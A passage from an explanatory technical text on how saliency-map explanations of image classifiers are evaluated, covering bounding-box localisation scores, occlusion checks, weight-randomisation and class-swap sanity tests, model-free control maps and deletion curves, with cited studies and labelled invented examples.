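In the audit, a radiologist's outline of the lesion replaces the box, and the breast replaces the image. The score is in bits, and each bit is a factor of two. A uniform map scores 0, a map with twice as much saliency per pixel inside the outline as outside it scores +1, and a map with half as much scores −1.

The second formula mixes 1% of a uniform map into the real one. Otherwise, a map with no saliency inside the marked area would score minus infinity, and so would any average that included it. The lowest possible score is now about −6.7 bits for a small lesion. The highest possible score still depends on the size of the marked area. It is about 9.0 bits when the area covers 20% of the image and 12.9 bits when it covers 1.3%, the median for the lesions in the audit. Jaheen therefore also adjusted for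 lesion area when comparing groups of patients.

The table compares two invented maps of the same correctly classified photograph, A and B, with a uniform map and a map that spreads all its saliency evenly over the central half of the image. The box covers 20% of the image and lies within that central half. Map A has 45% of its saliency in the box and map B has 10%. The lifts omit the 1% smoothing, which would change those of maps A and B by less than 0.02 bits.

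| Invented example | Share in the box | Size-adjusted share | Saliency per pixel, inside ÷ outside | Energy lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 45% | 2.25 | 3.27 | +1.7 bits |
| Map B | 10% | 0.5 | 0.44 | −1.2 bits |
| Uniform map | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Central half only | 40% | 2 | 2.67 | +1.4 bits |

Map A looks mediocre by the plain share because more than half of its saliency is on the background. It looks better by the size-adjusted share and the lift, because the box gets more than twice the saliency a uniform map would give it. But these two scores adjust only for the box's size, not its position. A map that marks the middle of every photograph would score almost as well as map A here, even though it contains no information about the classifier.

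Map B scores below both uninformative maps, so neither the size nor the position of the box can explain its score. It would still count as a hit in the pointing game if its highest pixel were on the object. But most of its saliency is on the surroundings, and the box contains only half as much saliency as it would in a uniform map.

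## When is a bounding box a fair stand-in for what the model used?

A bounding box is a fair stand-in only if separate evidence shows that the model relied on the object and on little else. The box must also be small enough that an unfaithful map would probably miss it. Otherwise, a high localisation score shows only that the map agrees with the box.

### From a correct prediction to a faithful map

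The argument for treating a box as ground truth has four steps:

1. The model classified the image correctly.
2. It therefore relied on the object.
3. A faithful saliency map would therefore lie in the box.
4. This map lies in the box, so it is faithful.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. The classifiers that recognised wolves by snow and horses by a copyright tag gave many correct answers without relying on the animal. Wang and colleagues assumed step 2 when they chose scores based on boxes, which they believed offer "a clear distinction between likely relevant features and irrelevant ones".

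Step 3 requires the model to rely on the object alone. If it relies on both a dog and the lawn, a faithful map marks both. Coarse maps can also extend past the edge of the box. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid is 16 pixels wide, so an object 40 pixels wide spans only two and a half cells.

Step 4 reverses the conditional in step 3. Even if every faithful map lies in the box, an unfaithful one can too. A box around a dog can contain one map that highlights its face and another that highlights its legs. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared several methods on one ResNet-50, including Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. On PASCAL VOC, the average IoU with the object's outline was 0.70 for Grad-CAM and 0.46 for LIME. Both methods' maps overlapped the object,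 but they often marked different pixels as important, with an IoU between the two maps below 0.4.

A map in the box can nevertheless be evidence of faithfulness. Let $q$ be the share of all maps that are faithful, $a$ the share of faithful maps that lie in the box, and $u$ the share of unfaithful maps that do. The share of faithful maps among those in the box is

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{in box}) = \frac{q\,a}{q\,a + (1-q)\,u}$$

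The table gives three invented cases in which half of all maps are faithful.

| Invented example | Faithful maps in the box ($a$) | Unfaithful maps in the box ($u$) | Faithful share of maps in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usually relies on the object, small box | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Model usually relies on the object, large central box | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Model often relies on the background, large central box | 50% | 60% | 45% |

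A map that falls inside the small box is strong evidence that the map is faithful, but one that falls inside the large box adds little to the 50% we started with. In the last row, it slightly lowers that probability, because unfaithful maps fall inside the box more often than faithful ones.

### Two readings of the same measurement

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) measured how much a classifier uses context, meaning background, by dividing the average saliency per pixel outside the bounding box by the average inside it. They took a high ratio as a sign that the classifier uses a lot of context. Kohlbrenner and colleagues adapted this ratio into the share of saliency inside the box, but used it to measure the quality of the saliency method rather than the classifier's use of context.

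If we count only positive saliency, either number determines the other. With $E$ for the share inside the box and $r$ for the fraction of the image that the box covers, the ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{(1-E)/(1-r)}{E/r}$$

A map with 45% of its saliency in a box that covers 20% of the image has a ratio of 0.31. That could mean the classifier relies mostly on the object, or that the saliency method is fairly good at finding the object. The first conclusion assumes that the method shows what the classifier used, and the second assumes that the classifier used the object.

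To see why, suppose that a share $p$ of the model's reliance is on the object. The saliency method wrongly places a share $s$ of this on the background, and a share $t$ of the reliance on the background inside the box. Then

$$E = p(1-s) + (1-p)t$$

This is a simplification, because reliance doesn't always divide neatly between regions. Even so, an $E$ of 0.45 could arise in different ways. The model may rely 45% on the object, and the method may show this perfectly. The model may rely entirely on the object while the method wrongly places 55% of the saliency outside the box. Or the model may rely entirely on the background while the method wrongly places 45% of the saliency inside the box.

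Bach and colleagues had some separate evidence about their saliency method, LRP. They first checked that adding noise to the highest-scoring regions lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score faster than adding noise to random regions. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio was high for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear against water and sky, and for indoor objects such as chairs and sofas. It was low for bicycles and cars. The deep network generally had lower ratios, and aeroplanes were among its lowest. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) similarly concludes from the network's ratios that context matters much more for chairs and sofas than for aeroplanes or sheep.

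Both classifiers were tested with the same boxes, so box size cannot explain the contrast on aeroplanes. But LRP needs different calculations for a Fisher vector classifier and a deep network, and that difference may explain part of the contrast. The average ratio can also be low even when a classifier relies on a background cue in some images. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that a deep network used border padding to recognise aeroplanes.

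Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied several variants of LRP to the deep network from Bach and colleagues' study, and the average share of the evidence inside the box ranged from 0.403 to 0.539. The network and the photographs were the same, so the difference came entirely from the saliency method. Anyone using these maps to measure context would attribute 46% of the evidence to the background with one variant and 60% with another.

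### Kohlbrenner's occlusion check

The share inside the box can measure a method's quality only if the model relies mainly on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues stated this assumption openly, acknowledged that both of their datasets might contain background cues, and tested it without a saliency map. They made two altered copies of each image, one with the dataset's average colour in place of everything inside the box and the other with it in place of everything outside. They then measured the change in the logit of the true class,

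$$\Delta f = f(x') - f(x)$$

where $x'$ is the altered copy. They grouped the images into 100 bins by box size and averaged the change within each bin. The models were two CNNs, VGG-16 on ImageNet and CaffeNet on PASCAL VOC.

On both datasets, hiding the object lowered the logit more than hiding the background, and the difference was clearest for small objects. The result for small objects is also the most convincing, because hiding an object whose box covers 10% of the image removes only a ninth as many pixels as hiding the background. For a large box, hiding the object removes more pixels, which could explain part of the larger drop.

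The check therefore supports the claim that, on average across many images with boxes of similar size, the object affects the logit more than the background does. That is a good reason to distrust a saliency method that puts most of its saliency on the background across a whole dataset, but it doesn't establish that a higher share of saliency in the box is always better. For example, if hiding the object lowers the logit by 8 and hiding the background lowers it by 4, a map entirely inside the box would get a perfect localisation score even though it leaves out a substantial effect of the background.

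The averages are also a poor guide to any one image. For example, in an invented set of 100 images with boxes of the same size, 80 have a logit drop of 10 when the object is hidden and 2 when the background is hidden. In the other 20, the drops are 1 and 12. The average drops are 8.2 for the object and 4.0 for the background, so the model passes the check even though it relies mainly on the background in a fifth of the images.

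The averages also don't show which classes depend on background cues, because each bin combines all the classes with boxes of that size, up to 1,000 on ImageNet. A cue like the copyright tag, which appears only in some photographs of one class, would hardly change the result. The averages include misclassified images as well.

Hiding one region at a time can miss some forms of reliance. If a classifier can recognise a horse from either the animal or the tag, hiding one leaves the other visible, and the logit may hardly change in either copy. Filling the hidden region with a flat colour also brings the problems of choosing how to represent missing pixels.

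### Conditions for using a box

The occlusion check is more useful when an evaluator applies it to each image, because they can then keep only the correctly classified images where hiding the object lowers the class score sharply and hiding the background barely changes it. Repeating the check with a blurred fill would show whether the result depends on the flat colour. The evaluator should also report the cut-off and the number of images that pass, since a strict cut-off may leave an unusual selection.

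For the remaining images, step 3 of the argument is reasonable, and a map that lies mainly outside the box is probably wrong. It is harder to conclude that a map inside the box is right, because that requires a low chance level. The box should therefore be small and preferably away from the centre of the image. An outline of the object is better than a box, but neither can show whether the model used the dog's face or its legs.

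Comparisons between saliency methods should use the same model and the same images. The model then relies on the same parts of each image whichever method is tested, so any difference in the scores comes from the methods. The method with the higher score still isn't necessarily more faithful, because a method can score well by leaving out a background cue that the model uses.

### Boxes as a measure of alignment

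A box needs much less justification if the aim is to measure how closely a map matches human judgement. Researchers often call this alignment, and it corresponds to plausibility. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight datasets for this purpose, with tasks from recognising pets to detecting tumours. One has boxes around prohibited items in security X-rays, and the other seven have pixel-level outlines.

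Alignment matters in medicine because a doctor may use the map to find the disease, and a map that points elsewhere is little help, whether the fault lies with the model or the saliency method. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large collection, one group of radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and a second group outlined the same findings independently. Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than the second group's, and the gap was largest for small or irregularly shaped findings. Hospitals should therefore be careful about using these maps to locate small lesions. The comparison cannot show whether the network relied on something else or Grad-CAM put the evidence in the wrong place.

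Saliency-Bench scores faithfulness separately from IoU, using an insertion test that adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image and tracks the model's confidence. The two scores can disagree. For a ResNet-18 that classified people in photographs as men or women, Integrated Gradients had the highest IoU of six methods, at 0.344, but the lowest insertion score, at 0.363. Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.130 and an insertion score of 0.688. Across the six methods and two networks, the correlation between IoU and the insertion score ranged from 0.24 to 0.83. The insertion test has its own weaknesses, including its use of blank pixels, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the map with the higher IoU is wrong.

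The main objection to treating alignment as faithfulness is that networks use context. Rao and colleagues cite *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, in which Shetty, Fritz and Schiele measured how context affects classifiers. Rao and colleagues' own test, the grid of four photographs, avoids the problem because each photograph includes the object's usual surroundings.

One of the Saliency-Bench datasets shows how context could lower an alignment score. Its 281 scans with pancreatic tumours come from one collection and its 80 normal scans from another, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could introduce a bias. A network might learn to recognise the collection, as the COVID-19 networks did with X-rays, and a faithful map would then mostly highlight areas outside the tumour. The six methods had IoUs of only 0.05 to 0.13 on this dataset. Such a cue could explain the low scores, but so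 could poor saliency methods or the difficulty of outlining small tumours.

### How people judge maps on the object

People may trust a map more because it marks the object they expected, but user studies provide only indirect evidence about this. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, who each saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three images from one ImageNet class with their maps. They estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified images of that class correctly and judged which of six other images it would get right.

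Participants' trust in the maps and in the classifier did not differ significantly between the three methods. But the average share of saliency in the box was also similar, from 0.39 for Grad-CAM to 0.44 for guided backpropagation. The experiment did not compare maps that highlight the object with maps that highlight the background, so people may still trust the first kind more.

Grad-CAM maps had the smallest share of their saliency in the box, but participants who saw them estimated accuracy best. Their estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Within the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation groups, however, estimates were better for classes with more saliency in the box. A 10-point increase in the share went with an error 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for guided backpropagation. The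 relationship was not significant for LIME.

Participants may have taken a map on the object as a sign of an accurate classifier, and often been right. But the relationship is based on only 12 classes, which could also differ in object size and in how easy their accuracy was to guess. By contrast, Kares and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues, whose 2022 work introduced the HIVE framework for user studies, found that localisation scores did not indicate how well people could use the maps to judge whether a prediction was correct. None of these results shows that maps in the box are more faithful, because estimating a classifier's accuracy is a different task from identifying the pixels it used.

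### Models trained to put saliency in the box

Developers can also train a model until its saliency maps move onto the object. The localisation score then becomes part of the training target, which makes it much weaker as an independent check.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. They used 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The model received a reward for a correct answer, another for the right format and a third equal to the share of saliency inside the box. On test questions, that share rose from 19.26% for the original model to 30.08%. Similar training without the saliency reward reached 25.32%, so the saliency reward accounts for less than half of the increase.

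A version trained with the saliency reward alone had an average accuracy on nine benchmarks only 0.6% below that of the full version, even though its answers weren't checked during training. This suggests that the model learned to use the relevant regions better, but it may still have used the rest of the image.

Gong and colleagues designed their map to be fast enough for training, so it counts only the direct contributions of image patches to the output and ignores information that arrives through other tokens. They cite earlier findings that these indirect contributions are minor, but a reward based on direct contributions could increase them by encouraging the model to use background information indirectly. They ran their deletion and insertion tests of the map on the smaller 3B base model, before the saliency training, so the tests don't show whether the training has this effect.

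Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained image classifiers with object outlines instead of boxes. They added a term to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average Grad-CAM value inside the outline, $\beta$ is the average outside it and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The comparison networks were trained with rougher regions proposed by CLIP, a model trained on images and text. On photographs of pets, a vision transformer trained with the outlines had an IoU of 80.2%, compared with 3.2% for the CLIP version. Their accuracies were 85.5% and 85.9%. Two classifiers can therefore be about equally accurate while their maps highlight very different regions.

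The networks trained with outlines also did better in tests that removed or inserted the highlighted pixels. Averaged over six architectures and three datasets, the area under the confidence curve was 39% lower for removal and 35.3% higher for insertion than with the CLIP regions. This is evidence that the maps became more faithful as well as better aligned, although Hundal and colleagues caution that alignment alone does not guarantee faithfulness.

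Grad-CAM can highlight the object even when the network also uses the background, because it computes its scores in the network's late layers, where each cell can depend on a large part of the image. A cell over a dog can therefore also contain information about the grass around it. A network could reduce the added loss by moving background information into the cells over the object. Grad-CAM would then mark the dog, but changing the grass would still change the prediction. The removal and insertion results show that the highlighted pixels matter, so this is unlikely to be all that happened, but they don't show how much the background still matters. Checking that would require changing the background and measuring the class score, or at least using a saliency method that played no part in the training.

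## Does the map change when the model or the explained class changes?

With some widely used saliency methods, the map hardly changes when the model or the explained class changes. Guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights, and almost the same map for "teapot" as for "dog". Such a map can highlight the object in a correctly classified photograph, but it would do so whatever the network had learned, so it is not evidence of what the network relied on. Randomising the network's weights or changing the explained class can reveal this problem without a bounding box.

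### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights are lost cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image and class.
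3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

On Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, the test took 17 stages. A variant randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one with the signs and one with absolute values. Another compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. The last was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in both maps:

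$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\,m_A m_B + \epsilon_1)\,(2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + \epsilon_2)}{(m_A^2 + m_B^2 + \epsilon_1)\,(v_A + v_B + \epsilon_2)}$$

Here $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ is its variance, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score close to 0.

Guided backpropagation failed on every network and dataset because its maps did not change, no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too, for the same reason. Adebayo and colleagues judged that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps did change. But Grad-CAM's SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the similarity measure.

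Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remains because the method multiplies the scrambled gradient by the difference between the pixel and the reference, which still contains the picture. Sundararajan and Taly objected in a 2018 note that Integrated Gradients passes if the evaluator keeps the signs. Many evaluators discard them, and the resulting maps may show little but the image itself.

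### Training on shuffled labels

The other test by Adebayo and colleagues breaks the link between images and labels. They shuffled the training labels of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and trained networks on them until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%, which is possible only by memorising the labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing.

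Gradient maps from these networks differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit. Many values in the Integrated Gradients maps changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible, so an analyst could have mistaken the map for a legitimate explanation. The test requires training a new network, and the evidence comes only from these small, simple pictures.

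### Why the maps resemble edges

An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply. It uses only the image, so randomising a network cannot affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

They explained how this can happen with a very small network, which slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a$ be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient of the output $F$ at a pixel is then

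$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{u-d}$$

Here $w_d$ is the filter's weight for the neighbour at offset $d$ from the centre, and the sum runs over all nine offsets.

A pixel affects the gradient only through the on/off pattern around it. In a uniform area the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too, but at an edge the pattern can change.

In an invented one-dimensional example, a row of pixels has brightness 1 on the left and 0.1 on the right. At each position, the filter adds the pixel's own value to twice its right neighbour's and subtracts twice its left neighbour's. The result is 1 in the bright area and 0.1 in the dark area, so the ReLU is on in both. The result is negative at the two pixels next to the edge, so the ReLU is off there. The gradient is therefore 1 in both uniform areas, and 3, 2, −2 and −1 at the four pixels around the edge. Other weights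 would give other values, but the gradient can vary only where the on/off pattern does.

In a deep network, the plain gradient looks more like noise than like edges, so this is only part of the explanation. Nie and colleagues described how guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the input, which better explains why it keeps the outlines.

### The choice of task

A method can also fail the randomisation test because the maps from the trained and untrained networks should look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on that digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object and may cause the same problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which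 images the evaluator uses.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of an image than an untrained one. In one task, each image consisted of two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for one without the extra training.

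This shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the weights, although Yona and Greenfeld presented example maps rather than similarity scores. The result doesn't make the method more useful for an ordinary photograph of a dog. If a trained and an untrained network both produce maps that highlight the dog, readers cannot tell from the maps which network has learned to recognise dogs. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between the two methods, since both pass once the task is suitable.

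### Noise and unchanged layers

Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in the randomisation test. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images and found that these methods were clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding patches whose blurring lowered the class score.

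The similarity measure gives noisy maps good scores. Two random, independent maps have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also about zero, which is the best possible result in this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so gradient maps can score well without being informative.

The procedure also leaves lower layers unchanged when it randomizes the upper ones. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. In a VGG-16 with random weights above layer 12, LRP maps still marked a face, a hat and the outline of a fish, but not the lake or the grass.

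Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues compared two groups of signals passing through random weights, with every signal in one group at least $K$ times as strong as any in the other. By their theorem, for groups of equal size and $K = 10$, the weak group has about a 3% chance of contributing more than the strong one. Shortcuts in ResNets are another source of similarity because they carry signals past each group of layers. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left the new logits correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

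Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Guided backpropagation still fails the test, because its maps stayed the same even when no trained layers were left. Its good results in the blurring test don't necessarily show that its maps reflect the model's decision. Blurring the main object usually lowers the score of the correct class, so a method that only finds the main object could do well.

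In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by averaging over repeated samples. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, without using a similarity measure. A method that returns pure noise does not score well on Efficient MPRT, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation. Hedström and colleagues found both versions more reliable than the original, but neither removes the confounding by the task.

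*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based weather and climate models, randomises the weights with five seeds and compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps. It also compares the random models' maps with one another, which shows how much similarity to expect from the input and the network's design alone. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between the trained and random maps means little if the random maps also correlate with one another at 0.3.

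*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes passing these tests as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. For example, a program that generated a random picture using the network's weights as the seed would pass. Grad-CAM also passes, although it can mark parts of an image that have no effect on the output.

### Swapping the class

The class-swap test leaves the network alone. The evaluator computes a map $M_c$ for the predicted class $c$ and a map $M_{c'}$ for some other class on the same image, and measures how similar they are:

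$$s = \mathrm{sim}\big(M_c(x),\, M_{c'}(x)\big), \qquad c' \neq c$$

A similarity near 1 between the maps for two different classes means that the method has little class sensitivity. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, measures this similarity with either SSIM or ordinary correlation. The test works on a single image and, for most gradient methods, requires one more backward pass.

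Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested whether LRP maps change with the explained class on three ImageNet networks. For each image, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and one for a random group of ten other classes, and found that all four were almost identical. They attributed this to the forward pass, which determines which ReLUs are active and which value each max-pooling step keeps. The score can flow back only along these routes, whichever class it starts from.

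They extended the argument to guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and deconvolution. Deconvolution is an older method that keeps every positive signal in the backward pass, whether or not the ReLU was on. The argument fits the plain gradient less well, because the same routes can carry different values and signs for different classes.

The best recent evidence comes from Kavak and Wachinger, who used only correctly classified images and compared the map for the true class with the map for another class chosen at random. On a ResNet-50, the highest pixel was on the object in 84% of the guided backpropagation maps and 78% of the deconvolution maps, averaged over ImageNet and a dataset of pets. But the SSIM between the maps for the two classes was 0.98 for guided backpropagation and 1.00 for deconvolution, averaged over those datasets and a dataset of flowers.

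They also measured a faithfulness correlation by replacing 100 random sets of pixel values, each about 5% of the image, and correlating the total saliency of each set with the drop in the network's output. The correlation was about zero for both methods. The table gives their results for the same network on ImageNet alone.

| Method | Highest pixel in the box | SSIM with the map for a random class | Faithfulness correlation |
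|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 82.5% | 1.000 | −0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 89.4% | 0.955 | −0.001 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 89.9% | 0.873 | −0.006 |
| Plain gradient, with signs | 71.4% | 0.381 | −0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 77.3% | 0.489 | 0.031 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise references | 90.3% | 0.305 | 0.151 |

A guided backpropagation map for an image of a dog looks almost the same whether it is meant to explain "dog" or an unrelated class. The network scores the two classes differently and uses different features as evidence for each, so the map cannot show why the network classified the image as "dog". An evaluator who relied on the pointing game would still choose guided backpropagation over ordinary Integrated Gradients.

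The faithfulness correlations are weaker evidence, because the plain gradient also scores about zero even though its maps change a lot with the class. On two of Kavak and Wachinger's other faithfulness measures, guided backpropagation did better on this network than Integrated Gradients with a black reference. The plain gradient also shows that a low SSIM is not enough to establish that a map is faithful, since noise lowers SSIM here as it does in the randomisation test.

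### When the map should stay the same

Two classes can share evidence. The table shows an invented classifier that distinguishes huskies from malamutes, a similar breed. Each logit is the sum of contributions from three regions.

| Region (invented example) | Contribution to "husky" | Contribution to "malamute" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Ears | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
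| Snow | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

Faithful maps for the two breeds would look much alike, with the face highest in both, so their similarity is not a reason to reject the method. But neither map shows why the classifier preferred "husky", which depends mostly on the ears. The evaluator can find the reason by explaining the difference between the two logits. With the signed gradient or Integrated Gradients, this means subtracting one map from the other. Gu and colleagues did something similar for LRP by subtracting a map for all the other classes together and keeping only the positive values.

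The choice of the other class therefore matters, as results for a video classifier show. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on VideoMamba, a network that processes the patches of a video in sequence. They used clips from Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects. The methods included Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM; MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this kind of network; and their own method, READ.

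| Method | Correlation after randomising the weights | Correlation with the runner-up class | Correlation with a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

All three methods pass the weight test, but Layer-CAM's maps stay similar whichever class it explains, which suggests the similarity is an artefact of the method. MambaLRP's maps are similar only for the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. This similarity could well be correct, because the two most likely actions in a clip often involve the same hand and object. The evaluator can't tell from the correlations whether MambaLRP's 0.70 or READ's 0.45 is closer to the real overlap, and would have to change the shared region and check whether both class scores change. A lower similarity isn't automatically better, since a method that exaggerates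 the difference between two classes is also unfaithful.

Discarding the signs can also make a map look as if it ignores the class. In a classifier with two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\frac{\partial P_2}{\partial x} = -\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial x}$$

In a two-class classifier, the gradient maps of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so their absolute values are identical. An evaluator who takes absolute values would get a similarity of 1 even for a method that responds perfectly to the class. The test should use signed maps for these classifiers.

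A network can also be changed without changing its behaviour. Kindermans and colleagues designed a test that adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to cancel it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists this test as a complement to weight randomisation. Because the network's output stays exactly the same, a map that changes fails the test.

### Control maps that use no model

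A control map is computed from the image alone, or from nothing at all, so it cannot contain information about the classifier. It shows how well a map can score without any. An edge map gives each pixel the size of the local change in brightness $I$:

$$C_{\text{edge}}(u) = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial I}{\partial y}\right)^2}$$

A local-contrast map gives each pixel the standard deviation of brightness in a small window around it. It marks textured areas, such as fur or grass, more evenly than an edge map does. Centred and random maps, which give the chance level for localisation scores, also use no model.

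Trędowicz and colleagues included a centre map in their comparison. Its highest pixel was inside a box around the hands or objects in 70% of the video frames, the same as for Integrated Gradients and slightly more than Layer-CAM's 66%. A random map scored 44%. These results give no evidence that the location of Layer-CAM's peak contains information about the classifier.

Edge and contrast maps matter most for individual photographs, because they can resemble a saliency map that highlights the object or one that highlights the background. Suppose a dog's bounding box covers 30% of the image in each of two photographs. In the first, the dog stands against a clear sky, and 80% of the edge map falls in the box. In the second, it lies in long grass, and only 25% does. If a saliency method puts 82% and 27% of its saliency in the two boxes, it may simply be highlighting texture, since the edge map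 gives almost the same percentages without using the classifier. A viewer who hadn't seen the edge map might conclude that the classifier relied on the dog in the first photograph and the grass in the second.

The evaluator should therefore score the control maps on the same images and measure how closely each saliency map resembles them. *GNN-VIEW* similarly correlates both the trained model's map and the random models' maps with the raw input. If the trained model's map resembles the input no more than a random model's does, training has not added to the resemblance.

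A saliency map that looks like an edge map may still be correct, because a classifier can rely on outlines. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by the output of an edge detector and got a picture much like some saliency maps, but that alone could not show whether the network used the edges. The resemblance is strong evidence of an artefact of the method if the map also stays the same both for a network with random weights and for an unrelated class.

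## Does the prediction change when the highlighted pixels are removed?

Removing enough of the highlighted pixels almost always changes the prediction, but so does removing enough random ones. The result supports a saliency map only if the class score falls faster than it would with random pixels removed, and if the fall comes from the missing evidence and not from damage to the image. The test needs no bounding box, so it doesn't penalise a map for marking background that the model relies on.

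### Deletion and insertion curves

The standard tests come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, the paper that introduced the random-mask method of that name. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Record the model's probability for the predicted class on the original image.
2. Rank the pixels from the highest saliency to the lowest.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in the ranking to zero and record the probability again.
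4. Repeat until no pixels are left, then calculate the area under the curve of the probability against the fraction of pixels removed.

With $p_k$ for the probability after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

If the map is faithful, the probability should fall steeply, which gives a small area under the curve. The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels with the highest saliency first, so a large area is better.

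Neither area means much without a control. In an invented example with four steps, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 when the evaluator removes pixels in the map's order, which gives an area of 0.21. If a random order gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, its area is 0.41, so the map ranks the pixels better than chance. If the random order also gives 0.21, the map does no better than chance. One random order can score well by luck, so Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, averaged the results of 100.

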